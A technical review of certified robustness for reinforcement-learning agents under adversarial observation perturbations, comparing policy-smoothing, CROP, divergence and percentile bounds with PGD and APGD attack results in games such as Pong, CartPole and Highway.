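An agent that plays a fixed sequence of actions, whatever it observes, might win 90 per cent of the time in a game with some randomness. Changing the agent's observations cannot change its actions, so its true worst-case win rate is also 90 per cent at any perturbation budget.

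The certificate for this agent is about 0.61 at B = σ, 0.24 at 2σ and 0.04 at 3σ. The win rate stays at 0.9 under every attack, whether the attacker uses the budget uniformly, at the start or at carefully chosen moments. The gap at 2σ is therefore 0.66, and all of it is slack in the certificate, because even a perfect attack would not reduce it.

The slack arises because the certificate uses the agent's recorded returns but not the causes of its losses. This agent loses one game in ten through bad luck in the environment. The recorded returns would be the same if it lost whenever the smoothing noise in one direction exceeded 1.28σ, so the proof has to cover that case too. In that case, a perturbation in the same direction would cause many more losses. If the agent never lost and there were no sampling error, the formula would certify a win rate of 1 at every budget.

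Kumar and colleagues mention an agent of this kind when they describe their Atari experiments. The original games are deterministic, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, which would make it trivially robust. To rule this out, they use versions that add randomness to the agent's choice of actions. A memorised sequence then no longer wins every time. Once the agent loses some games, its certificate begins to fall as the attack budget grows, even though attacks still cannot affect it.

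A researcher who could replay the same random events in the environment with fresh smoothing noise could remove this slack. For each fixed set of events, the agent that ignores its observations either always wins or always loses. The formula leaves probabilities of 1 and 0 unchanged, and their average over many sets of events is 0.9, the true worst case. For agents that use their observations, certifying each set of events separately and averaging the results also gives a bound at least as high as the usual one, ignoring sampling error. The method would take a lot of computation, because each set of events would need thousands of replays to establish a probability close to 1.

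Most useful agents cannot ignore their observations throughout an episode, but many can misread some of them without losing much reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that in Pong, the agent's actions matter much less while the ball is far away or moving away from its paddle. Perturbations at those moments do little harm, which the certificate does not take into account.

### A full game of Pong

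Pong shows especially clearly how the assumed worst case differs from an actual game. Kumar and colleagues mainly use a version that ends after the first point, typically after about 100 steps. In this version, the certificate exceeds an ordinary agent's score under attack. In the full game, which the first player to score 21 points wins, the certificate was too low to guarantee any advantage over the ordinary agent, and they describe it as vacuous.

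Their explanation is that the rounds of a full game are only loosely connected. Between rounds, the paddles keep their positions and the ball keeps its momentum, but the ball's position resets. A perturbation in one round can therefore have little effect on the score in later rounds. In the certificate's worst case, by contrast, one perturbation can spoil all later reward.

Kumar and colleagues also explain the failure in terms of noise. To do the same damage in every round, an adversary needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For 25 rounds, it needs five times the budget it needs for one, and the agent would need five times as much smoothing noise to keep the same guarantee. But the ball is no easier for the agent to see through the noise in a longer game.

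A hypothetical game of 25 rounds gives an idea of how much the assumption about connected rounds lowers the guarantee. The agent wins each round with probability 0.99 under smoothing noise, and no round affects another. The adversary has a total budget of 5σ. If it perturbs each round by σ, the single-round formula guarantees a win probability of 0.91 per round, or about 22.7 wins in total. If it divides the budget among only five rounds, the guaranteed total is about 22.5.

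The certificate for the whole game does not use the fact that the rounds are separate, so it must also hold for a game in which the first observation decides how many rounds the agent wins. Ignoring sampling error, it guarantees 19.6 rounds, about three fewer than the calculation for separate rounds. This guarantee is considerably weaker, but still far from vacuous.

Sampling error lowers the certificate much more in this example. To guarantee 19.6 rounds, the researcher would have to know that the agent's chance of losing more than five or six rounds is below one in a million, which ten thousand games cannot establish. With the DKW inequality, the certificate at B = 5σ falls to less than a tenth of a round. Kumar and colleagues used the DKW inequality for the full game of Pong but do not report how much of the failure comes from sampling error. Part of what they attribute to the loose connection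 between rounds may therefore come from the number of games they recorded. Wang and colleagues certify only the one-round version.

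## Bounds on the mean, on percentiles and on every episode

Policy smoothing uses a list of scores to calculate a guaranteed average return. Other certificates guarantee an unchanged action at one step, a median score or a minimum score for every episode, and some use more information than the scores. For the same agent, the gap between the certified score and the score under attack can be wide or zero, depending on which certificate is used.

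### Guarantees for a single step

Earlier certificates cover one decision at a time. According to Li and colleagues, CARRL (Lütjens and colleagues, 2020) calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value across all observations within a distance ε of the one received. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound. According to *CROP*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also certify individual states by analysing the network, and train the agent to keep its preferred action despite perturbed observations.

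*CROP* instead uses noise to certify the agent's actions. At every step, the agent averages its Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. The radius formula that Wang and colleagues later used for CAMP gives a limit below which no perturbation of the observation can change this choice.

The formula rescales the Q-values to lie between 0 and 1, so the radius depends on their assumed range. Sun and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1, 100 noisy copies, and average Q-values of 3 and −3 for the two best actions. The radius is 0.007 if Q-values can range from −10 to 10, and 0.086 if they can range from −3.5 to 3.5. *CROP* estimates the range from sample episodes. Its agent clips the Q-values to that range before averaging them, so the radius is valid for the agent that acts on the clipped values, although Sun and colleagues object that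 too narrow an estimate would overstate the radius. They avoid the need for a range by counting how often each action comes out best among the noisy copies.

*CROP* reports that during each point in Pong, the radius is small while the ball flies towards the opponent, grows as the ball comes back, and collapses once the opponent has missed. The agent's actions are therefore easiest to change when they matter least. An attack that perturbs the agent whenever a small change flips its action would waste much of an episode budget on these moments.

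A radius at each step does not guarantee a result for the whole episode. Suppose a CartPole episode lasts 200 steps and the radius is above 0.1 at 199 of them. An adversary with a per-step budget of 0.1 may be able to change the action at the remaining step. The cart and pole would then pass through different states, for which nobody has computed a radius, and the action may be easy to change at every one of them. The agent could drop the pole soon afterwards.

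Guaranteed Q-values have a similar limitation. They are lower bounds on the network's estimate of future return, and they don't account for errors in that estimate or for attacks at later steps.

### Searching through the changed actions

If every radius in an episode is larger than the per-step budget, the attack cannot change any action. In a deterministic environment, the return under attack therefore equals the return without one. *CROP* extends this idea to larger budgets with a search. From a fixed starting state, it computes how large a perturbation must be before the agent might choose each alternative action. If the budget is that large, the search follows both the alternative and the original action, computes new radii at the states it reaches, and branches again. The lowest return on any branch is a lower bound on the return of every episode from that starting state. The search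 then raises the budget to the next value at which another action becomes possible.

This bound uses the rules of the game, unlike the Φ formula from policy smoothing. If a wrong move in Pong is harmless because the ball is far away, the branch with that move ends with the same score and the bound does not change.

The search takes a lot of computing time. With two actions and 200 steps there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and some runs took four to five days even though the search skips many of them. The researchers searched the first 200 steps of the Atari games but only the first 10 of CartPole and Highway.

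They compared the bound with a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, a standard method that improves a perturbation in small steps, here ten per observation. The attack return equalled the certified minimum over a wide range of budgets. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both numbers equal the unattacked return when the budget is below every radius. The episodes are also short, and the CartPole plots cover only returns between 7 and 10, so there was little room for a gap.

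In Freeway, a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a road. RadialRL, an agent trained to limit its worst-case loss, had a certified minimum of 2 points in this game at a per-step budget of 1.2 with σ = 0.75, and 1 point with σ = 1. In Highway, the gap between the score under attack and the certified bound was noticeable for RadialRL and CARRL at large σ. The researchers suggest that either a stronger attack or a better bound might close it.

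The statistical confidence in these minimums may be very low. Each state's radius holds with 95 per cent confidence, and if the search relies on N of them, *CROP* puts the confidence in the whole result at 0.95ᴺ, which is 60 per cent for 10 states and 0.6 per cent for 100. *CROP* argues that N is usually small because attackers can perturb only a few steps, but its bound covers an adversary who perturbs every step. Doubling the allowance for sampling error in each Q-value would be enough to give 95 per cent confidence in the whole result over about 8,000 states.

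The same search could handle an episode budget, although *CROP* doesn't use it that way. Each changed action would use up at least the square of its radius, and the search could discard any branch where these squares added up to more than B². The lowest return among the remaining branches would then be a bound that allows for the adversary's best possible timing. Unlike the policy-smoothing bound, it could be higher for an agent whose damaging mistakes take large perturbations to provoke.

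### Straight lines and curves for the mean

*CROP* also has a bound on the mean return, for an agent that draws noise once per step as in policy smoothing. It takes the average return over noisy episodes without an attack and subtracts

√(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) × B/σ,

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns and B is ε√H, the largest episode total under a per-step budget. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths out abrupt changes in the agent's behaviour, so the expected return can fall only at a limited rate as the perturbation grows. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz continuous.

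An agent might win 90 per cent of its games without an attack, with a win scored 1 and a loss 0. At B = 0.5σ, the Lipschitz bound subtracts about 0.40 and so guarantees a win probability of 0.50, while the Φ formula guarantees 0.78. If an attack cut the agent's win rate to 85 per cent, that rate would be 35 percentage points above the Lipschitz guarantee and 7 above the Φ guarantee.

Most of the difference comes from a constant that is twice as large as necessary. The Φ formula never falls by more than about 0.4 per σ of budget, so subtracting half as much is enough and raises the bound to 0.70. The remaining 0.08 arises because this bound falls in a straight line, while the Φ formula falls more slowly at first.

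The Lipschitz bound is even looser when an agent's returns cover only a small part of the possible range. In CartPole, where returns lie between 0 and 200, it subtracts 160 points from every agent's average return at B = σ. An agent that always lasts 110 steps gets a certified mean of −50, while the integral for policy smoothing gives 110. *CROP* itself calls this bound too loose for practical use.

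They also warn that it does not cover adversaries who react to the noise during the episode. Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives a higher bound that holds against such adversaries.

### Bounds from a divergence

Mu and colleagues bound the mean return using the distribution of whole episodes. An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. A divergence measures this change as a single number, which is zero if the attack leaves the distribution unchanged. With Gaussian noise, the adversary's budget limits the divergence. Their method, ReCePS, finds the lowest expected return of any distribution within that limit.

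The simplest example is total variation, the largest change that the attack can make to the probability of any event. Li and colleagues prove that for a perturbation of size B, it is at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. At B = 0.5σ this bound is 0.20, so an agent that wins 90 per cent of the time without an attack still wins at least 70 per cent of the time under attack.

For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, which compares an event's probability under attack with λ times its probability without one. They tune λ to get the best certificate. In the win-or-lose game, λ = 1 gives 0.70 again, but λ = 1.7 gives 0.78, the same as the Φ formula. If returns take many values, each score threshold has its own best λ, so no single λ is best for all of them.

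The table compares the bounds for the agent that wins 90 per cent of its games, ignoring sampling error.

| Bound on win probability | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, as published | 0.50 | 0.10 | none |
| Lipschitz, with half the constant | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total variation | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Φ formula, or hockey-stick with the best λ | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

All four bounds hold for the same agent, whichever attack is used. Replacing the first bound with the last at B = σ would narrow the gap by 51 points.

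Mu and colleagues first use 1,000 noisy episodes to choose the values of two variables in an optimisation problem. To get their bound, they then evaluate the problem's objective at those values on 10,000 fresh episodes and subtract an allowance for sampling error. Any permitted values give a valid bound, so a poor choice lowers the certificate without invalidating it.

The method also covers other kinds of budget. For an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all entries of all the observations, Mu and colleagues use total variation. The limit they print is 2Φ(B/2σ² − 1), which would be 0.32 even with no perturbation, so it is probably a misprint for something close to the version that Li and colleagues prove. The Φ formula would give a better bound here too. The ℓ2 size of a set of perturbations is never larger than its ℓ1 size, so the formula's 0.78 at B = 0.5σ also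 holds for an ℓ1 budget of 0.5σ, for which total variation gives 0.70.

Mu and colleagues also certify agents against an adversary who directly changes a limited number of the agent's actions. In this setting, the agent randomises its actions instead of its observations, taking a wrong action with some probability at each step.

Their plots for CartPole and Freeway show the attack return alongside their bound and the policy-smoothing bound, but they give no figures for the gap. They report that their bound's advantage over policy smoothing shrank as σ grew. They suggest this is because more noise makes the returns more variable, so the average they use in the optimisation is less accurate.

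### Percentiles of the return

A percentile bound guarantees how well the agent does in a stated share of episodes. For the p-th percentile, *CROP* uses the recorded returns without an attack, but reads off a lower percentile,

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The certified median (p = 0.5) is the 16th percentile of the unattacked returns at B = σ and about the 2nd at B = 2σ.

The CartPole agent described earlier lasts 200 steps in 90 per cent of its episodes and falls after 50 in the others. At B = σ, its certified median is the 16th percentile of its unattacked returns, which is 200, and its certified mean is about 142. If an attack had no effect, the agent's median return would equal the certified median, but its mean return would be 43 points above the certified mean. At B = 2σ, the certified median drops to 50 and the certified mean to 85, so the same attack would leave a gap of 150 points for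 the median and 100 for the mean.

The two certificates contain the same information, because averaging the certified percentiles over all values of p gives the certified mean from policy smoothing. A single percentile leaves out the rest of the distribution, which can make the certificate look better or worse.

*CROP* calls its median bound much tighter than its mean bound in the comparison with PGD attacks. Part of that improvement comes from replacing the Lipschitz constant with the Φ formula, and part may come from comparing medians. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

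A percentile bound exists only up to a budget that depends on the number of recorded episodes. With 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the median return can be certified only up to a budget of about B = 3.4σ. Beyond that, even the lowest recorded return may be above the percentile the formula requires. Over 500 steps, the length *CROP* uses for Atari games, a budget of 3.4σ corresponds to 0.15σ per step.

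Sun and colleagues use the same formula for agents with discrete actions and those with continuous ones, such as forces on a robot's joints. Their agents have considerably higher certified percentiles than earlier smoothed agents, largely because the new agents work better under noise.

They estimate the bound from 1,000 episodes, and their allowance for sampling error looks too small at large budgets. They subtract about 0.04 from p before applying the formula, but the error comes from estimating the percentile that the formula produces. For the median at B = 2σ, the subtraction lowers the required percentile only from 2.3 to 1.8, so they use the 18th-lowest of the 1,000 returns. The chance that this return lies above the true 2.3rd percentile is more than one in ten, while they intend it to be one in twenty.

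### A penalty for variable returns

Li and colleagues extended the divergence method to a score that penalizes risk,

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return and β is negative. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β means more caution. Suppose a CartPole agent lasts 20 steps in half of its episodes and 200 in the others. If we scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then at β = −0.6 its average of 110 steps becomes a score of 98. An agent that always lasts 110 steps keeps the full 110.

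Moderate caution in training raised the certified returns, but too much lowered them again. In Lunar Lander, the certified mean began to fall between training β values of −0.7 and −0.8. The pattern was similar when Li and colleagues certified a score that penalizes risk instead of the mean.

Li and colleagues also tested an agent that maintains a machine as it wears out, where the reason is easier to see. The agent observes the wear on a scale from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2 before breakdown and 5 after it, and the best rule is to repair once the wear passes a threshold. Cautious training lowers the threshold, and they argue that the agent therefore still repairs a badly worn machine when an adversary makes it look somewhat healthier. If the threshold drops further, the agent repairs too often and the certified return falls.

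The advantage of cautious training was greatest at large budgets, but some of those budgets are too large for a useful guarantee. In Lunar Lander, the noise has σ = 0.05 and the budgets go up to 1, or 20σ. Even if an agent succeeded in all of 10,000 unattacked episodes, the success rate guaranteed by the Φ formula would be below 1 per cent at a budget of 6σ. Over most of the range, the certificates may therefore reflect little more than each agent's worst recorded episodes. Li and colleagues report no returns under attack, so their results do not show whether cautious training narrows the gap.

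Li and colleagues state their method for every ℓp norm with finite p, but it assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof justifies that assumption for ℓ2 budgets, and therefore for ℓ1 budgets too. The proof doesn't justify it for p above 2, because spreading the budget over several steps then increases the total ℓ2 size. With p = 4, an adversary who spreads the budget evenly over 200 steps reaches almost four times the ℓ2 size of a single perturbation that uses the whole budget, so the certificate could be too high. Li and colleagues' experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2.

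### Matching the attack score to the bound

Suppose an attack with B = σ leaves the CartPole agent from the percentile example lasting 200 steps in 70 per cent of its episodes and 50 in the rest. Its average return under attack is 155, its median is 200 and its worst episode is 50. The certified median of 200 equals the median under attack, so there is no gap. Comparing it with the average return would wrongly suggest an error in the proof, because the certificate is 45 points higher. The certified mean of 142 is a bound on the average return, which is 13 points higher, and the episodes that end after 50 steps don't contradict it.

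A mean bound should therefore be compared with the average return under attack, as Wang and colleagues did, and a percentile bound with the same percentile of the attacked returns. The risk-sensitive bound should be compared with the same risk-sensitive score, calculated from the attacked episodes with the same β. Using their average return instead would widen the gap by the risk penalty, which was 12 points for the agent that lasts either 20 or 200 steps.

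An absolute bound applies to every episode, so it should be compared with the worst episode under attack from the same starting state. *CROP* ran one attacked episode from the state used in the search, which is enough for a given attack if the environment and the agent are deterministic. An average over random starting states would include episodes that the bound doesn't cover.

Comparing the bounds also requires the same agent and the same budget. The mean and percentile bounds in *CROP* apply to an agent that draws noise once per step, while the absolute bound applies to one that averages over 10,000 noisy copies. In CartPole, the mean and percentile bounds cover 200 steps and the absolute bound covers only 10. The values of the three bounds alone are therefore not enough to tell which method is tighter for a given agent.

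Sun and colleagues publish both certificates and attack scores for their agents with discrete actions, but the difference between the two isn't meaningful. The certificates bound a percentile for an agent that draws noise once per step, against attacks with an ℓ2 budget for the whole episode. The attack scores are averages over five episodes for an agent that takes a vote among many noisy copies, against attacks that can change each pixel by only a limited amount at each step.

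## Attacks run against certified agents

Kumar et al. and Wang et al. both computed policy-smoothing certificates and then ran attacks with an ℓ2 budget for the whole episode. Their attacks search for a perturbation in almost the same way, but appear to differ in when they use the budget and in whether the agent still adds smoothing noise while under attack.

### How the attack spends its budget

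At each step, Kumar and colleagues' attack uses the Q-values for the true observation to list the actions whose Q-value is at least λ_Q below the best action's. If there are none, it leaves the observation unchanged and saves the budget.

For each action on the list, the attack uses a form of PGD to search for a small perturbation that would make the agent choose that action. The search starts at the true observation and moves 0.01 at a time in the direction that most increases the network's preference for the target action. If a move would exceed the remaining budget, the search pulls the observation back to the edge of what the budget allows. It stops as soon as the agent would choose the target, to avoid using more budget than necessary, or after covering a distance of twice the remaining budget. Among the actions it can induce, the attack picks the one with the lowest Q-value and carries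 the unused budget forward.

Suppose an adversary in CartPole has a budget of 0.5 left, the Q-values are 80 and 72, and λ_Q is 6. The difference of 8 exceeds the threshold, so the attack searches for up to 100 moves. If the agent switches actions at a perturbation of 0.12, the adversary has √(0.5² − 0.12²), or about 0.485, left. If the switch takes a perturbation of 0.4, the attack still goes ahead, leaving only 0.3. Because the threshold applies to the difference in Q-values and not to the size of the perturbation, the attack may use much of its budget on a wrong action that barely passes the threshold and then have too little left to cause a worse one later.

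The penalty on perturbation size does affect the attack in Mountain Car, where the agent drives a car out of a valley by choosing its acceleration. The acceleration can take any value in a continuous range, so there is no list of target actions. The attack instead minimises the Q-value of the agent's action plus λ times the squared size of the perturbation.

Most of these agents choose each action from several recent observations, and the adversary can perturb an observation only when it is new. The attack therefore stores both the true and the perturbed observations. It uses the true ones to judge how good each action is and the perturbed ones to predict what the agent will do. Sometimes an old perturbation causes another wrong action, so no new perturbation is needed. The attack exploits this when it happens but doesn't plan for it.

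Kumar and colleagues found that without smoothing, the CartPole agent with five observations was much easier to attack than the one with a single observation. They suggest this is because its network is more complex, with 20 inputs instead of four. False readings that stay in its memory may be another reason.

### The thresholds

Kumar and colleagues tried several thresholds in each environment:

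| Environment | Values of λ_Q |
|---|---|
| Pong, one round | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Pong, full game | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7 |
| CartPole, five observations | 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| CartPole, one observation | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 1 |
| Freeway | 0, 0.06, 0.12 |

The agents' Q-values discount future reward by 1 per cent per step. A CartPole Q-value should therefore not exceed 100, so a threshold of 10 is quite demanding. In one-round Pong, where a win is worth one point, a win 70 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.5. If the Q-values are accurate, an attack with a threshold of 0.5 cannot begin until about the last 70 of the round's roughly 100 steps.

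For each budget, the main results use the threshold that lowered the average return most. This is fair because the adversary knows the budget and can choose a threshold to suit it. However, picking the lowest of several noisy averages makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. If all four CartPole thresholds worked equally well, the lowest of their 1,000-episode averages would typically be about one standard error too low, which is at most 3 points.

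Kumar and colleagues also plot the results for each threshold separately. Within an environment, only the rule for when to attack changes and the search stays the same, so these plots come closer to a test of timing than anything else in the two papers. But a test against front-loaded allocation needs a threshold of 0, at which the attack makes any harmful change of action that its remaining budget allows. The lowest threshold for the CartPole agent with five observations was 4, and the agent with one observation was attacked at a threshold of 0 only in its unsmoothed version. Freeway is the only environment where a smoothed agent was attacked at both a zero threshold and higher ones.

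### Attacking an agent that adds noise

A smoothed agent adds fresh noise after the adversary has chosen the perturbation, so the adversary cannot be sure what the agent will do. Kumar and colleagues handled this with a technique from attacks on smoothed image classifiers. Their attack searches for a perturbation that gives the target action the highest Q-value, averaged over 128 random draws of the noise. For past observations, it uses the noise the agent actually added.

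Although this attack saves its perturbation budget for steps where it can do more damage, the smoothed agents scored well above their certified returns. Here the certificate and the attack return belong to the same agent, so the gap between them is the certificate's slack plus the attack's shortfall, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether a loose certificate or a weak attack caused it.

They suggest that one reason the attack may have failed is that a smoothed agent acts on a single draw of the noise, whereas a smoothed classifier's answer depends on its average. The target action may have the higher Q-value on average but not on the draw the agent gets.

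Suppose the difference between two Q-values changes linearly with the observation, and a perturbation of 0.1 is just enough to make an agent without noise choose the wrong action. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.2, the agent already makes this mistake 31 per cent of the time without an attack. The attack pushes the observation by 0.1, to the point where the two Q-values, averaged over the noise, are equal, and stops. This raises the probability of the mistake to 50 per cent, an increase of only 19 percentage points. A perturbation of 0.3 would raise it to 84 per cent but would use nine times as much of the squared budget.

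Any attack would face at least some of this difficulty, because no adversary can see the noise in advance. Even the best one has to accept that some perturbations will fail, so the noise raises the agent's true worst-case return as well as its return under attack. The attack by Kumar and colleagues also has weaknesses that a better adversary could avoid. It always stops where the averages cross, even at a critical moment when a larger perturbation might be worthwhile, and it counts the full loss of Q-value from an action that the agent may not take. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of these weaknesses from the protection that noise gives against every adversary.

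### Comparisons with undefended agents

Kumar and colleagues give more prominence to their finding that in CartPole and one-round Pong, the undefended agent's attack return was below the smoothed agent's certified return. Together with the usual ordering for each agent, this gives

true worst case, undefended ≤ attack return, undefended < certified return, smoothed ≤ true worst case, smoothed.

Barring sampling error, this proves that the smoothed agent has the better worst case at that budget. The conclusion holds even if the certificate is loose and the attack is weak, because a stronger attack would only lower the undefended agent's score and a tighter certificate would only raise the smoothed agent's guarantee.

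The comparison can show that smoothing helped, but not that it failed to help. For the full game of Pong, for instance, the certificate is vacuous, yet the smoothed agent's true worst-case return could still be higher than the undefended agent's.

Comparing a smoothed agent's certified return with an undefended agent's return under attack also does not measure the gap between certified return and attack return for either agent. Suppose the smoothed agent has a certified return of 120 and the undefended agent scores 60 under attack. The smoothed agent might score 125 or 195 under the same attack, so its gap could be 5 or 75 points. Kumar and colleagues report only this kind of comparison for the CartPole agent with one observation, because they never attacked the smoothed version.

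### The experiments of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues attacked agents in CartPole, Highway, one-round Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist, and averaged the returns over 1,000 episodes. They compared CAMP agents with agents trained in the ordinary way on noisy observations. In CartPole, the training noise was 0, 0.2 or 0.6 and the budget ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. In Highway, the noise was 0, 0.8 or 1.6 and the budget went up to 2.0.

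In Highway, every ordinarily trained agent lost much of its return at budgets of 0.4 and above, while the CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. In Bank Heist, the ordinarily trained agents' returns fell quickly as the budget grew, and the CAMP agents held up better. The Atari agents were generally harder to attack than the non-Atari agents, however they were trained.

Wang and colleagues argue that using the attack budget early explains part of the gap. Comparing their attack returns with those of Kumar and colleagues, whose attack saves budget, would not settle this, because any difference could come from the agents. Wang and colleagues report that even their ordinary noise-trained agents had different certified and attack returns from those in the earlier paper by Kumar and colleagues. They suggest that the reasons are a different software library and, in the Atari games, a different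 pixel scale.

The attack may also be a poor test of CAMP agents in games with more than two actions. It uses the agent's own network to pick the most harmful action, but CAMP trains that network to rank actions, not to estimate returns, so the action with the lowest output may not be the one that reduces the return most. An adversary with access to the reference network from training could use its Q-values instead, and might do more damage. This matters less in CartPole, where there is only one wrong action.

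### PGD and APGD

Wang and colleagues searched for perturbations with two methods. The first, PGD, is essentially the search Kumar and colleagues used, with the same step size of 0.01 and the same limit on the total distance. The second, APGD (Auto-PGD), starts with longer steps and halves them during the search.

Smaller search steps can save budget. If the agent changes its action at a perturbation of 0.101, a search that moves 0.01 at a time will stop at about 0.11. A search that moves 0.001 at a time could stop at about 0.101 and use 16 per cent less of the squared budget. Wang and colleagues argue in their conference slides that APGD's smaller perturbations let it attack at more time steps. They also removed APGD's usual random starting point, because the displacement quickly used up the budget.

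The settings in the paper make this advantage less certain. APGD's first step is 5 per cent of the total budget, or 0.01 to 0.05 in CartPole. That is at least as long as a PGD step, so APGD uses less budget only if the search lasts long enough for the steps to shrink. In Bank Heist the first step is half of the total budget. If that step changes the action, the attack stops there, having used a quarter of the squared budget, so it can do this only four times in an episode.

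Where APGD lowers the return more than PGD, it may be finding perturbations that PGD misses, or ones that use less of the budget and so leave enough for more steps. Neither involves waiting for a moment when a perturbation would do more damage, and nothing in the paper suggests that the two attacks use different rules for when to begin, so the difference in return doesn't measure the value of good timing. To isolate timing, a researcher would have to keep the search fixed and change only the threshold.

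### A threshold of zero

The pseudocode of Wang and colleagues contains a threshold, a "Q value gap" q, that serves the same purpose as λ_Q. An action should become a target only if its Q-value is at least q below the best action's. As printed, the test subtracts the actions' labels instead of their Q-values, presumably by mistake. The paper gives the step size and search length but no value for q.

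Wang and colleagues probably set the Q-value threshold to 0 in their CartPole attacks. Their guide to reproducing the experiments lists the files that hold the attack results, and the file names for both PGD and APGD contain "threshold=0". They do not explain the label, but related code supports reading it as the Q-value threshold. Mu and colleagues, who reused attack code from the policy-smoothing paper, have a setting called "q_threshold" and set it to 0.0 in an example for Freeway.

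If this reading is right, the attack changes the agent's action whenever the remaining budget allows, even if the Q-values differ by only a fraction of a point. That fits Wang and colleagues' statement that their attacks use up the budget from the first step on. If so, this early use of the budget also came from a setting they could have changed, since their pseudocode allows a higher threshold. They describe the PGD attack as the same one that Kumar and colleagues used, but Kumar and colleagues' results show the best of several thresholds at each budget.

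The guide's evidence covers only the CartPole agent with one observation and σ = 0.2, and its attacks run for 100 episodes instead of 1,000 to save time. The threshold may have been higher in the other environments. The flow chart of the attack in Wang and colleagues' slides is evidence against this, because it goes straight from computing the remaining budget to perturbing the observation, with no check on how much the action matters.

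### Whether the attacked agents added noise

Neither the pseudocode nor the flow chart has a step in which the agent adds smoothing noise. The σ in the attack results may therefore describe only how Wang and colleagues trained each agent.

This is an inference from their descriptions of the attack, and the pseudocode is not entirely reliable. It has a slip in the threshold test, and its last lines use the symbol for the reference network when selecting the agent's action, although the attack is supposed to target the primary network. The noise may also have been left out by mistake. Wang and colleagues have published their code, and running it with and without the noise would show how much the noise matters.

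If the agents were attacked without noise, the certificates do not cover them, and an agent's true worst case can be above or below the certified return of its smoothed version. Both can happen in the one-step game that attains the bound, in which the agent wins if its reading is no more than 1.28σ above the true value. With noise, the certificate guarantees a win rate of 61 per cent at B = σ and 41 per cent at B = 1.5σ. Without noise, the agent wins every game at B = σ, because the adversary cannot push the reading past the threshold, and loses every game at B = 1.5σ, because the adversary always can. Its win rate is 39 percentage points above the certificate at the smaller budget and 41 below it at the larger one. Neither difference shows that the certificate is loose or has failed, because the certificate applies only to the agent with noise.

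The missing noise would then be a third cause of the gap, in addition to the two that Wang and colleagues name. Removing the noise could raise the return because the agent's observations are more accurate, or lower it because the adversary can predict every action. Which effect is larger will depend on the environment and the budget.

### Budgets too large for a useful certificate

At some of the budgets that Wang and colleagues tested, almost any attack would produce a gap between attacked and certified returns, because sampling error limits how high a return 10,000 episodes can certify. The table shows this limit for a CartPole agent that survives all 200 steps of every noisy episode, using separate Clopper–Pearson bounds at the confidence levels that Kumar and colleagues chose.

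| Budget | Highest possible certified return, σ = 0.2 | Highest possible certified return, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 197 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 175 | 199 |
| 0.6 | 112 | 197 |
| 0.8 | 39 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 186 |

At σ = 0.2 and a budget of 1.0, no agent could have a certified return above about 6. Under the simulator's equations of motion, the pole takes at least eight steps to fall past 12 degrees, even if every push is in the wrong direction. Even an adversary in complete control of the cart would therefore leave a gap between the agent's return and its certified return, so the gap at this budget is not evidence that the attack was badly timed.

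The same thing happens in Pong. Wang and colleagues tested budgets of up to seven times the smaller noise level. At the largest budget, a perfect record in 10,000 rounds certifies a win rate of only about 0.02 per cent. An agent that won one round in a hundred under attack would far exceed its certificate in relative terms but would hardly be robust. At the larger noise level, the same budget is 3.5σ, and a perfect record certifies a win rate of 47 per cent.

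The CartPole agents trained with σ = 0.6 are a better test because their ceiling stays above 180 at every budget. But noise of 0.6 is almost three times the angle at which the episode ends, so running the attack without it could change their returns considerably.

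## Uniform, front-loaded and strategic spending of a budget

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to attacks that start spending their budget at the first step and continue until it runs out. In a small enough game, we can compute the best possible attack exactly and measure how much less damage an attacker does by spending the budget early or evenly. The difference can range from none of the possible damage to most of it, depending on the game.

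### Larger perturbations at fewer steps

An adversary with episode budget B who perturbs all T steps equally can use a perturbation of size B/√T at each step, since the squared sizes of the T perturbations add up to B². An adversary who perturbs only k steps can use B/√k at each, which is √(T/k) times as large.

An ℓ1 budget over time limits the sum of the perturbations' sizes. Dividing a budget B equally allows perturbations of size B/T over all T steps, or B/k over only k steps, which is T/k times as large. A per-step budget allows no such increase, because the limit at each step is the same however many steps are attacked. The table compares three budgets that all allow a perturbation of 0.1 at every step of a 100-step episode.

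| Budget | Size at all 100 steps | Size at ten steps | Size at one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 over the episode, B = 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| ℓ1 over the episode, total 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The first two rows illustrate the conversion B = ε√T, which Sun and colleagues also use. A certificate for an episode budget of B = 1 therefore covers every adversary who stays within 0.1 at each of 100 steps, but a certificate for a per-step budget of 0.1 covers episode budgets only up to 0.1.

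Another practical drawback of uniform allocation is that the adversary has to guess how long the episode will last. If it plans for 200 steps of CartPole and the episode ends after 50, three quarters of the squared budget is unspent.

### A 100-step example

An example episode has 100 steps and an adversary with B = 1. The first 90 steps are worth 1 point each and the last ten are worth 11 points each, so an agent scores 200 if it is not attacked. A perturbation of 0.3 changes the agent's action at any step. A wrong action loses the points for that step and has no other effect.

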